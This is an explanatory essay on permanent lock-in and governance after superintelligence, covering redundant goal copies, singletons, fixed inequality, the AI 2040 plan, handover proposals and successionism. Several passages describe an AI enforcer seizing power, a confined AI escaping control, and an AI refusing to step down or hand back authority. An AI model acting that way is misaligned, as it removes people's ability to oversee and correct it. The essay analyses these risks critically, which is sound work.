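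### Copies that repair one another

Exact preservation over such a long time may be possible even though every storage device eventually fails, because unreliable parts can make up a very reliable whole.

Suppose three computers each hold a copy of an AI's goal. In any period, each copy has a 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted. At the end of the period the computers compare their copies, and the majority version overwrites any that differs. The goal survives unless at least two copies go wrong in the same period, and the chance of that is

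3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

With five copies, three would have to go wrong together, which has a chance of about 0.00001.

| Copies | Chance of losing the goal in one period | Average number of periods before that happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 3,400 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 100,000 |
| 7 | 0.0000003 | 2.9 million |

If each period is a year, seven copies preserve the goal for nearly three million years on average. With 21 copies, the chance of losing it within a trillion years is about 1 in 30,000. Storage is cheap, so cost wouldn't prevent anyone from keeping extra copies.

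The calculation assumes that copies fail independently. Suppose there is also a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that something corrupts all of them at once, such as a flaw in a chip they share, a bad software update or an intruder with the right password. Five copies will then fail about twice as often as in the table. A hundred copies will last 100,000 years on average, and so will a million, because extra copies don't protect against a shared fault. Using different hardware in different places helps, but every site may still use the same program to count the votes.

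Voting also cannot correct a goal that was wrong from the start, because the computers compare the copies with one another, not with what the founders meant. If the founders wanted people to flourish but wrote the goal as people reporting that they are satisfied, the system would preserve that mistake for three million years.

### Bostrom's singleton

MacAskill's recipe starts with a single dominant power, which Bostrom calls a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) writes that it can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its territory, such as taxes and who gets which land.

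A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, however that agency treats people. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or an AI that kept the peace and otherwise left people alone, so that they hardly noticed it. Bostrom also includes a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another, if it spread until everyone had reason to obey it. North Korea is a tyranny but not a singleton, because it can't control its neighbours.

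A singleton could prevent arms races, which separate powers may be unable to stop even if they all want to. But if it goes bad, so does the whole civilisation. When a single country adopts a ruinous economic system, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake or invade it, and reformers can point to places where life is better. Under a bad singleton, there would be nowhere to emigrate to and no better place to point to. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might reduce this danger by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within it.

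He thinks it more likely than not that civilisation will eventually form a singleton, partly because people have moved from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. That trend is less steady than it sounds, since large empires have repeatedly broken up and the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193, mostly because colonies became independent. His stronger reason is that whoever gets far enough ahead in AI could stop everyone else from catching up. He adds that a singleton might then be stable forever if surveillance and mind control let it prevent any challenge from within.

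### How short-lived power could extend itself

MacAskill looks for events with what he calls persistent path-dependence, meaning that history could easily have gone the other way, the effects last for a large part of civilisation's future, and we can tell in advance whether they make that future better or worse. He is arguing against people who think that the effects of anything we do, except preventing extinction, will fade over thousands of years.

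AI-run institutions are only one way the outcome could become permanent. If rulers never aged, there would be no succession. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading himself in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. That regime might be less stable than he suggests. Stalin trusted nobody and wanted to rule alone. His copies would be the same, but only one could hold his position, so each would have reason to get rid of the others. A ruler devoted to a doctrine would be safer with copies, since they would all want to advance that doctrine.

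Rulers could also design their subjects. If most minds were made to order, a dictator wouldn't need secret police, because he could have citizens who sincerely admired him. Even without a dictator, if parents and companies gave all new minds the moral views of the day, nobody would grow up to question them. A zealot who could edit his own mind might make his faith immune to evidence, and his neighbours might be under pressure to prove their loyalty in the same way.

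No ruler would need all these tools at the start. MacAskill describes a world government that can secure itself for ten years, uses those years to secure the next twenty, and uses those to secure the next forty. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". It is harder than it seems, because the risk of falling has to keep shrinking from one stage to the next. Suppose the government has a 90 percent chance of surviving the first ten years and the same chance of surviving each longer stage. It then has about a 35 percent chance of getting through ten stages, which take 10,230 years, and it will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk instead halves with every stage, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the chance that it never falls is about 81 percent. Because each stage is twice as long as the last, halving the risk per stage means cutting the average yearly risk to about a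 quarter each time.

Lock-in could happen even among rival powers. If defence became much easier than attack and stayed that way, every power could keep what it had, and the division of resources at that point would become permanent. MacAskill thinks this could happen with ownership of the stars. If whoever arrived first owned them, the groups that were strongest then would stay the strongest, and an auction would favour the richest. Two countries could also sign a treaty that AI systems on both sides enforced forever. Defence has had the advantage before, for example in the age of castles, but attackers always found a way to overcome it. For the advantage to be permanent, attackers would have to reach a point where there were no new ways left to find.

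MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century, so most of it would remain in 2100. He expects most of the fall to come from something other than extinction or an AI takeover. He gives this estimate as a personal judgement and shows no calculation.

### Fortunes that never change hands

Inequality could become permanent without anybody planning it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate from one generation to the next. They think he was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers to use it. A third hammer adds little when there are only two hands, so as the rich accumulated capital, it earned them less and wages rose. That correction stops once robots can use the hammers.

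Inequality is commonly measured with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income but 0.75 for wealth, and about a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. If all income came from capital, income would be spread about as unequally as capital. For stocks, which would probably gain most from automation, the coefficient seems to be well over 0.9. The highest income coefficient recorded for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

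If everyone then saved the same share of their income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and had no bad luck, the ranking of families by wealth would stay the same. A family with a hundred times as much as its neighbours would still have a hundred times as much a thousand years later. In practice the rich save more and have access to better investments, so the gap would grow. If the richer family's capital grew by 11 percent a year and its neighbours' by 10, the ratio between them would double about every 77 years.

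In the world Trammell and Patel describe, a family that spent its capital could never earn it back, whereas today its children could start again by working. Poor countries would similarly be unable to catch up. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, because their workers became much more productive with imported machines. Once machines can run without workers, each country's relative income would stay roughly in proportion to its starting capital.

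Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that this is an extreme case. Labour's share of income can fall to nothing only if people have no advantage left in any task or capital keeps accumulating forever. He doubts the second because machines lose value, and faster progress makes them lose it sooner. Suppose a $100,000 robot earns $40,000 a year. If it wears out slowly and loses $10,000 in value each year, the owner makes $30,000. If next year's model is so much better that this one loses $40,000, the owner makes nothing, and nobody builds another. Accumulation could therefore stop with capital's share at 60 or 70 percent, and people would still have wages to save from.

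His objection is sound against a wage share of exactly zero, but the ranking could become fixed while the share was still well above zero. If wages were 5 percent of all income, a hard-working family might live comfortably and still have no hope of catching up with one that owned factories.

The bigger assumption is that property lasts. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but he lists several premises they leave unstated. Humans must stay in control and remain the main owners of capital, and everyone must respect their claims indefinitely and without limit. He finds this combination absurd. He expects AI systems to end up with nearly all property if they are allowed to own it, because they would be better investors than humans. Barring them from owning it would make it hard for them to do business at all. *On owning galaxies*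 attributes the belief that company shares will one day buy galaxies to a lack of imagination.

Mowshowitz and his opponents agree that a functioning democracy could tax fortunes on this scale if it chose to. So could any other government with enough power over the owners. Wars, revolutions and land reforms have broken up great estates many times. Inequality therefore lasts only as long as somebody enforces the owners' claims, so permanent inequality would be more a result of political lock-in than a separate route to it.

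Writers also disagree about whether permanent inequality would matter. Scott Alexander, in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, calls rule by a few oligarchs a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and abundance, meaning that few outcomes lead to it. In *Open Thread 415* he conceded that differences in money might be permanent even if everyone were richer than today, and that it might grate to have a neighbour whose moon was forever 20 percent bigger than yours. But oligarchy seems more likely than he suggests, because abundance would not automatically be shared, and people with no bargaining power would depend on the goodwill of whoever owned the machines.

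### Skills that nobody keeps

A civilisation could also become unable to turn back because it had forgotten how. In the 2000s American engineers needed more Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads and last made in the 1980s. The factory that made it had kept few records, and nearly everyone who had worked on it had retired or left. The engineers spent years and tens of millions of dollars recreating the process, and at first the product failed. The old method had relied on an impurity that none of the original workers had known was important.

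Most lost skills could probably be recovered, but the danger is that recovery would take too long. Suppose machines grow all the food, and people decide to stop using them. The world's grain stocks would last three or four months. If it took two years to train enough farmers and build tools that humans could use, most people would starve first.

A country could keep this option open cheaply by paying perhaps one person in a thousand to go on farming, doing surgery or running power stations without AI, much as some armies still teach soldiers to navigate by map and compass. But the spending would look more wasteful every year that nothing went wrong.

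### Whether a fixed goal stays fixed

Even if the copies never fail and the institution survives, the goal can still drift, because somebody has to apply it to situations the founders never imagined. A constitution written in 2030 might promise every person a vote and forbid anyone to kill a person. Three centuries later, the AI would have to decide questions that the unchanged text doesn't answer, such as whether an emulated mind that runs for an hour and then stops is a person, and whether two uploads who have merged have one vote or two.

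MacAskill's remedy is to wake the original AI and ask it. That gives a consistent interpreter, but the original has never thought about merged uploads either, and its answer might depend on which case it heard first or how somebody described it. On the loose definition used by Finnveden and colleagues, this may still be lock-in, since the founders' choice rules out most other futures, even if they didn't choose the one that results. Simple goals would drift less. Unfortunately, an order to keep one family in power would be much easier to apply in a strange new world than an order to treat people justly.

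Rivals are the other obstacle. A decade-long lead in AI might allow one power to subdue everyone else, but a lead of a few months might not. A balance of power would also have to hold in space, where *How to make the future better* warns of a grab for the solar system's resources.

The rulers could also leave the future open by giving every law an expiry date, letting later generations amend the constitution, and keeping many different societies going. MacAskill sees why they might be tempted to lock in their own values instead. A liberal government that left the future open would risk fascists later taking control, and a fascist government would have the same fear about liberals. Each could come to think it reckless to take that risk, and whichever felt this most strongly would be the most likely to lock in its values.

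### Locking in safeguards

A narrower kind of lock-in might avoid this. The rulers could let people choose their own values and permanently forbid only a few acts that would end all further choice, such as killing everyone or seizing power forever.

Some constitutions have tried to make certain provisions permanent. Germany's, adopted in 1949 after the Nazis had used legal means to abolish democracy, forbids any amendment that would remove its protection of human dignity or democratic government. The American constitution of 1787 also put some provisions beyond amendment. One guaranteed each state an equal vote in the Senate unless it agreed otherwise. Another stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. The founders included it as part of a bargain they thought necessary to hold the union together. It did less damage than it might have because it had an end date, and Congress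 banned the imports as soon as it could.

The German clause is a safeguard, but it also expresses a value, since it bans abolishing democracy. It differs from the slave-trade clause in how much it leaves later voters free to decide. Under the German clause, they can choalmost any policy and change their minds again, whereas the slave-trade clause took a decision away from them and gave it to slave traders. A reasonable test for a permanent rule would be whether the people living under it could still reach nearly every outcome except the irreversible ones.

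Even a rule that passes the test has two problems when a superintelligence enforces it. First, somebody has to define "seizing power forever", and an early mistake in the definition would also be permanent. Second, an enforcer strong enough to stop every would-be tyrant could seize power itself. German judges can interpret their clause badly, but they have no army. How well an AI enforcer protects against tyranny depends on how well the AI is aligned.

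An expiry date avoids the first problem but weakens the protection, because a patient plotter can wait for the rule to expire. One compromise would let a very large majority change the rule, with a delay of decades between the first vote and the last. Angry or frightened voters would then have time to reconsider, and an error in the rule could still be corrected.

### How far each outcome could be undone

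A change can be irreversible because it is physically impossible to undo, because nobody is able to undo it, or because the people who could undo it don't want to. The outcomes people worry about differ greatly in which of these senses apply.

| Outcome | Physically impossible to undo? | Would anyone be able to? | Would they want to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Yes, if no DNA or records survive | Perhaps an AI, if they do | Doubtful |
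| Inherited edits | No, if laboratories keep the old sequences | Yes, over a generation or more | Often not, if the edited are content |
| Destructive uploading | Yes, for the original brain | No, but others could still have biological children | Uploads might not |
| Loss of control to AI | No | Only the AI | It would have little reason to |
| Lost skills | No | Yes, given years and supplies | Not while the machines work |
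| Fixed inequality | No | Whoever controls the enforcers | Not if they are the owners |

Human extinction is the clearest case, but it might not leave our part of the universe empty for good. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would eventually build a civilisation. He also gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no one else did. Multiplying the chances that each fails to appear gives about a one-in-four chance that nobody replaces humans, so cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would make an empty future only about a quarter of a point less likely. These odds are guesses, and the possibility of another civilisation in fifty million years is little comfort to anyone who cares about humans in particular.

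Nobody can reverse genetic edits or uploading for a person who has undergone them, but there could be ordinary humans again as long as unedited DNA and some knowledge of how to raise children survive. It is more likely that nobody will want to go back than that the DNA or the knowledge will be lost.

Losing control to an AI affects every other row in the table, though it looks milder there than extinction because the AI could in theory hand power back at any time. A population that still governs itself can respond to a bad round of embryo edits by returning to the stored sequences, or to a shortage of farmers by paying people to learn farming. Once it has lost control, it can do these things only if the AI lets it.

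## Who would govern and what place humans would have

Writers who expect superintelligence disagree about who should be in charge once it exists. Some want humans to keep control and take perhaps thousands of years to settle anything important. Others would give authority to a trustworthy AI, and a few would be content for machines to replace humanity. People may get to choose only once, because an AI strong enough to govern the world would also be strong enough to refuse to step down.

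### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

The best-known list of possibilities is in *Life 3.0* (2017) by the physicist Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Tegmark asked whether humans would be in control in each scenario. The last column below shows instead whether humans could still change course.

| Scenario | Who holds power | Do humans survive? | Could humans still change course? |
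|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Property owners, mostly machines | Yes, but not securely | Only on their own land |
| Benevolent dictator | One AI, openly | Yes | No |
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads, with no superintelligence | Yes | Yes |
| Gatekeeper | Humans, but an AI blocks any other superintelligence | Yes | Yes, except on superintelligence |
| Protector god | A hidden AI | Yes | Only as far as the AI allows |
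| Enslaved god | Whoever controls a confined AI | Yes, while the controls hold | Only the controllers |
| Conquerors | AI | No | No |
| Descendants | AI | No, they die out gently | No |
| Zookeeper | AI | A few | No |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state | Yes | Only the rulers |
| Reversion | Humans who have given up modern technology | Yes | Hardly, without relearning it |
| Self-destruction | Nobody | No | No |

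Humans survive in nine of the twelve, but ordinary people could still change most things in only two, the egalitarian utopia and the gatekeeper.

Five scenarios are supported by arguments. The conquerors scenario follows from Bostrom's reasoning that an AI with almost any goal would seek resources that humans control. Self-destruction requires only nuclear weapons or engineered germs. The 1984 scenario follows from the argument that if anyone could build a dangerous AI on ordinary computers, only constant surveillance would stop everyone from doing so. The gatekeeper scenario relies on the claim that whoever gets far enough ahead in AI can hold everyone else back. The enslaved god scenario is close to what AI companies are trying to build, but it lasts only as long as people can confine an AI cleverer than they are.

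The other seven scenarios mostly illustrate possibilities. An AI might keep people in a zoo out of curiosity, for example, but nobody has shown that curiosity is more likely than indifference. A protector god AI that hid well enough would leave no evidence that it existed. It is unclear why nobody in the egalitarian utopia would ever build a superintelligence.

### The AI 2040 plan

The AI Futures Project published the most detailed recent proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. The group calls it primarily a recommendation rather than a prediction. The group doesn't expect governments to adopt the plan, but intends the plan's scenario as a forecast of what would happen if they did.

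In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing each other, which delays superintelligence to 2040. *AI 2040*, the post that announced the scenario, says superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030 (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026).

The two governments don't have to trust each other. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how they would check each other's AI chips. Only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories make them, all in the two countries or in places that depend on those countries. The factories would sell only to licensed customers, with inspectors from both sides watching. Investigators would trace existing chips through sales records, and the largest data centres are too big to hide. The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could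 find 98.5 percent of the chips, which would then go to data centres that the other side could inspect.

A government that hid the remaining 1.5 percent would have about a sixty-fifth as much computing power in secret as in its inspected data centres. The group calculates that a secret project of that size would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, which is one reason the plan doesn't stop AI for good. Alexander adds that arms-control treaties tend to fall apart, and that better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment too small to find.

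Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe the rest of the plan in their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. Companies would publish all their AI research, so that rivals could catch up and outsiders could see what values the companies were training into their models. Progress should also be reversible. If the agreement broke down, each side would lose the data centres built since it was signed, returning the race to roughly where it had started.

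| When | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China reach their agreement |
| 2032–33 | The economy grows by about 85 percent a year |
| Mid-2030s | Developers pause at AI that outperforms the best human experts |
| 2036–37 | Only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs |
| 2040 | Superintelligence arrives |

An economy growing by 85 percent a year doubles in about thirteen and a half months. Governments limit growth to one doubling a year by capping computing power and letting companies trade permits for it. A citizens' dividend replaces the wages people have lost.

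In a comment on the announcement, a reader quotes a footnote in which world output and the average person's real wealth both grow about 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70 percent a year for ten years. World output is now roughly $14,000 per person, so it would reach about $2.8 million. An ordinary person's share would depend on the dividend. If governments shared out a tenth of output equally, everyone would get about $280,000 a year.

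Under the plan, humans keep formal authority throughout the 2030s because the pause holds AI at a level they can still supervise. If nobody has solved alignment by the end of the decade, the pause can continue indefinitely. Authority passes to AI only after superintelligence arrives. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) describes an ending in which people willingly give all power to "virtuous" AI systems, which then run everything.

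### Doubts about the plan

The plan's supporters think it is unlikely to be adopted. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the AI Futures Project puts the chance that governments adopt something like it at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent risk of total catastrophe even if they do. Together, these estimates give a 4 to 17 percent chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo compares the plan to Russian roulette but thinks every alternative is worse.

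The most common objection to *AI 2040* is political. The plan requires both powers to accept intrusive monitoring of their most strategic technology, which *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* calls a "huge ask". One reader of the announcement doubts that politicians will think about AI in these terms by 2028. He also asks why an American government that feared superintelligence would leave it to private companies, when the country has nationalised companies before and once banned alcohol. Nationalisation seems a serious gap in the plan, because popular anger at AI companies could make it an easy campaign promise.

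Alexander thinks China might agree because it is losing the race and the agreement would turn a likely defeat into a tie. But by the same reasoning, the United States has less to gain. To agree, it would have to fear its own AI more than it feared China, as Kokotajlo thinks it should.

The plan could also become harder to reverse as it succeeds. In 2030, losing the newest data centres would be expensive. By 2037, nearly all Americans would live on income from those machines, and shutting them down would stop most of the economy. Each government might then doubt that the other would go through with a shutdown, just as people have doubted that a president would start a nuclear war over a broken treaty.

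The pause would leave people with little bargaining power even before superintelligence, because a dividend would replace workers' wages but not their ability to strike. As a reader of Astral Codex Ten points out, gradual disempowerment doesn't require superintelligence. *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes the dividend as part of the plan's system of governance, since the deal would collapse if the public bore the disruption while a few companies took the profits. That is a good reason to pay it in the first few years, when angry voters could still end the deal, but it is less clear what would keep governments paying later.

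In Programmable Mutter's *Machine god metaphors eat your brain*, the political scientist Henry Farrell argues that *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* make nearly the same prediction, that AI becomes godlike, and differ mainly in whether the god is good. He rejects this framing because he thinks it hides most of what people need to know to govern AI, and he prefers to treat AI as a social and cultural technology. His approach is useful for today's models but less helpful for deciding what to do if the systems that the AI Futures Project describes arrive.

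### Five versions of handover

Handover is the deliberate transfer of authority over civilisation from humans to AI. Its supporters want AI to rule for the benefit of humans, whereas successionists would accept humanity's replacement. Alexander insists on this distinction in *Against Against Handover*, published on Astral Codex Ten, and argues that the state exists to provide services such as public order and redistribution. He says cities would let robots collect the rubbish if they did it better than people, and he sees no reason to treat legislators' work differently.

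Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, sets out five versions of handoverism, from the weakest to the strongest: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God.

Kemalist AI takes its name from the followers of Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. Like Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Alexander fears a ruler whose soldiers and workers are machines that never refuse an order. If orders needed the approval of the president, the speaker of the House and the military chiefs, those few people could seize power together. So he wants the machines to be loyal to democracy rather than to any person or group.

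A difficulty with this is that any army defending a principle, human or AI, has to decide when somebody has violated it. Turkey's army saw itself as the guardian of Atatürk's republic, and it overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980. Alexander is right that every democracy already depends on human soldiers, but they disagree with one another, while a million copies of one AI would probably all reach the same conclusion.

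Alexander's *President Claude* imagines a 2028 election in which a constitutional amendment lets an AI run for office. The candidates are four well-known politicians and "Claude 10", a perfectly aligned AI that can't lie and wants only to serve. Alexander asks whether you would vote for it. Many people would if they accepted his description, but voters have no way to check it, because a good liar would seem honest too. Voters could still choose someone else four years later, which is an important safeguard, but only if the AI respected the result.

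Parliament of Angels gives every citizen an AI representative that learns their politics from essays or a questionnaire. It negotiates with everyone else's AI, then votes as its owner would with more knowledge and thousands of hours to spare. Owners can overrule it. This could improve on Californian ballot measures, where Alexander complains that special interests hide subsidies for themselves behind attractive titles. But if one company trained all the representatives and tilted each slightly towards its own interests, it could decide every close vote, and few owners would notice.

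The Night Watchman is named after the term in political philosophy for a state that does little more than prevent violence and theft. In the strongest version, called God, people would build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it was fully aligned, and ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit.

### Consent and self-government

Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, replied on 11 November. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that after three weeks in San Francisco she had found many people who considered rule by a benevolent AI one of the better outcomes. One of them, who builds AI at a large laboratory, told her that he didn't prefer it but could see no other option. She understands Alexander to favour the fifth version.

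Teslo asks how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent, and what role the consent of most of humanity would play. People would live comfortably but no longer decide the direction of their civilisation. She can't see what democracy would mean then, and she finds the promised utopia closer to a dystopia.

Alexander blames the instinct against handover on nationalism, the wish to see one of your own people on top. The Filipino leader Manuel Quezon, campaigning for independence from the United States, said he would rather have a government run like hell by Filipinos than one run like heaven by Americans. His voters had a reason besides nationalism to agree, because they could remove a bad Filipino government but not a bad American one. A city can also dismiss the firm that collects its rubbish, so comparing the state to a service provider supports only handovers that people can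 cancel. Teslo's objection is therefore much stronger against God than against President Claude.

Better engineering can't settle all of this disagreement. If an AI governed perfectly and everyone knew it, people who value politics only for its results would have no complaint, but those who think that deciding together is part of a good life would still have lost that part. Alexander seems to take the first view and Teslo the second, and both are ordinary views that people held long before AI.

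Control might also pass to AI without anybody choosing it. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives its author's own opinions, describes gradual disempowerment in business, with competition pushing owners to leave their companies to AI. It calls the unspoken acceptance of this a consensus. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, identifies the author as Dean Ball and says that he opposes giving the future to AI.

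Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, joined the opponents in late November. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes him as writing, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." He wants technology that gives all humans more power over their lives. But he finds it hard to imagine humans controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*. He thinks the industry would have to leave its "default path", but he doesn't say whether Meta is on it.

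Parekh would rather have billions of AI systems working for eight billion people than one or two running everything. That would spread economic power, but Alexander counters that even if everyone owned an equally good AI, someone would still have to command the army.

### Deciding slowly

MacAskill and Ord have proposed that humanity postpone the choice. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) proposes that people first make themselves safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, then hold a "long reflection" to debate what is worth doing before they do anything irreversible. MacAskill has suggested that the reflection might take tens of thousands of years.

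The case for waiting is that delay would do little harm compared with a permanent mistake. By Ord's figures, ten thousand years of discussion would put only about two millionths of the reachable galaxies out of reach. Only irreversible decisions would be on hold, so people wouldn't have to wait for medicine.

A long reflection would be hard to enforce, because somebody would have to stop every impatient group from launching probes or building its own superintelligence. MacAskill called this the lock-in paradox in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), because people may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse kind of lock-in. Hanson objected to the long reflection in a 2021 blog post, arguing that a government strong enough to hold everyone back would probably suppress much more than it needed to. His objection is sound, and nobody has shown how to build an authority that could prevent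 disasters for ten thousand years without becoming a disaster itself.

People might also never agree. Christians and atheists have long discussed their differences without reaching agreement. The reflection could still help if it only ruled out the worst options or ended in an agreement to divide space among people who wanted different things.

Under Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), an AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and then act on it. In *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, Shapira debates this plan with Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US. She objects that the plan left out humanity's consent, and that a small team acting on it would have been staging a coup. Shapira thinks consent is already part of the idea, because the AI has to follow what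 people would want. But the AI would only be predicting their consent, and a surgeon who correctly predicts that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask.

*AI 2040* allows about ten years, which is very short by Ord's standard. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that AI systems may think a hundred times as fast as people, but that humans thinking at their usual speed would limit social change. At that rate, AI systems could get through ten thousand years of argument in a century, and most humans would have to take the conclusions on trust.

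### Welcoming the successors

Successionists see less need for humans to make decisions. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, which would carry on its culture without its biology. Ten years later he wrote that people should give these machines every advantage and "bow out" once they could no longer contribute.

Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from rewards, told a conference in Shanghai in 2023 that humanity should embrace succession and prepare for it. He gave his reasons in a podcast interview in 2025:

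1. No single body speaks for humanity or decides how the world should run.
2. Researchers will work out how intelligence functions.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that AI, or people enhanced by it, will inevitably take over. His first premise overstates the difficulty of global agreement, since countries agreed without a world government to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations ratified the treaty. His fourth premise, that the most intelligent gain power, is doubtful among humans, because professors rarely run countries, but it may hold for a gap as wide as the one between people and chimpanzees. Even if Sutton is right on every point, he has shown only that succession will happen, and people can have good reason to delay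 something inevitable, as they do with death.

In *The Silicon Man*, Ginevra Lily Davis argues that humans have a purpose, writing that "man evolved to mine the silicon". She sees humans as an intermediary step, like a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then passes control to the main system. Teslo calls the essay the best account of the impulse to welcome human extinction. Davis's argument fails because evolution doesn't aim at anything, and humans have no duty to mine silicon just because they happen to be able to.

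According to Torres, Musk used the same comparison on 5 October 2026, when he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called this terrifying and took it to mean that Musk was ready to replace people with machines. That is the natural reading, because a bootloader is no longer needed once the computer is running. However, Musk didn't say in the post that humans should die or lose their rights, and people could survive on Earth while machines settled the galaxy. The post is still a big change for Musk, since Teslo notes that he first took an interest in AI partly to oppose the successionism of Google's co-founder Larry Page.

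Torres argues that advocates of AI rule haven't thought through how power would pass from humans to machines when almost everyone opposes it. In the essay's title, Torres asks whether the attempt could lead to war. Torres is describing what might happen, and supports only debate and persuasion. The argument is a fair challenge to handover as well as to successionism. Supporters of a plan that most people reject have to persuade, deceive or defeat the majority, and humans would be willing to trust the result only if they had been persuaded.

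Torres goes too far in counting Alexander among those who favour extinction. Alexander calls true successionism "very bad" and says AI safety exists to prevent it. He did write to Pinker that a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI would leave humanity in a "permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave", but someone can believe that and still want humans to survive.

The strongest objection to successionism is that nobody can tell whether the successors would be worthy. They might have no experiences at all. Moravec's comparison with children obscures this problem, because parents usually take for granted that their child has feelings. The comparison is also imperfect because children can usually grow up without their parents having to die.

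### What the public says it wants

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which well over 100,000 people have signed. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. The signatories include people with very different views on other issues, such as Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The signatures don't measure public opinion, because people chose whether to sign. The statement also doesn't define buy-in. An American referendum, for example, would exclude about eight billion people in other countries.

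Surveys of representative samples are better evidence. The institute commissioned one to accompany the statement. Gallup and the Pew Research Center have asked Americans about AI more generally, and the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to non-human minds, has asked about a ban. In 2021, IE University in Spain asked the question closest to handover.

| Survey | Sample | What it asked about | Result |
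|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When developers should build superhuman AI | 64 percent: never, or not until proven safe and controllable; 5 percent: fast and without regulation |
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | About 1,100 US adults | A ban on AI smarter than humans | 63 percent in favour |
| Gallup, 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | 80 percent in favour |
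| Pew, 2025 | 5,023 US adults | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 50 percent more concerned than excited; 10 percent more excited than concerned |
| IE University, 2021 | 2,769 people in 11 countries | Replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm | 51 percent of Europeans in favour; 60 percent of Americans against |

The wording of these polls matters a lot. The Future of Life Institute's 64 percent combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would accept it once it was proved safe, so it doesn't show that most Americans want a permanent ban. The institute also campaigns for restrictions. Gallup's question included data security, which worries many people who have never thought about superintelligence. Still, four organisations asking different questions all found Americans cautious, and there is hardly any evidence to the contrary.

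None of these surveys asked whether people would accept rule by an AI that they knew to be aligned, which is the case Alexander describes. Torres's claim that approximately all of the world's 8.3 billion people don't want AI to take over is hard to reconcile with the IE University survey, in which about half of the Europeans and three quarters of the Chinese respondents were willing to give an algorithm some seats in parliament. However, they answered before ChatGPT existed, and a few seats are much less than control of the world. They may also have been expressing their opinion of their politicians.

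## How people would live without necessary work

Even if people avoided every disaster, kept control of their civilisation and lived comfortably on what machines produce, as most Americans do on the dividend in *AI 2040*, they would still have to fill their days. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024), who had warned about superintelligence ten years earlier, asks what would give life meaning in a "solved world", where nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose.

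### Two kinds of redundancy

Bostrom distinguishes shallow from deep redundancy, as Hammerton (2024) explains in a review of Bostrom's book. Under shallow redundancy, nobody needs to do paid work, but people still have to exercise to be fit and study to speak Greek. Smith, a blogger, points out that Bill Gates doesn't need a job but still has to brush his teeth. Under deep redundancy, none of this effort is needed. For example, tiny robots condition people's muscles while they sleep, and an AI edits the Greek into their brains.

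Deep redundancy is probably much further away. To put knowledge of Greek into a brain, a machine would have to read perhaps trillions of synapses, work out what they encode, and change them without damaging other memories. Bostrom calls this a task for mature superintelligence in Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*. People might therefore live for a long time with only shallow redundancy.

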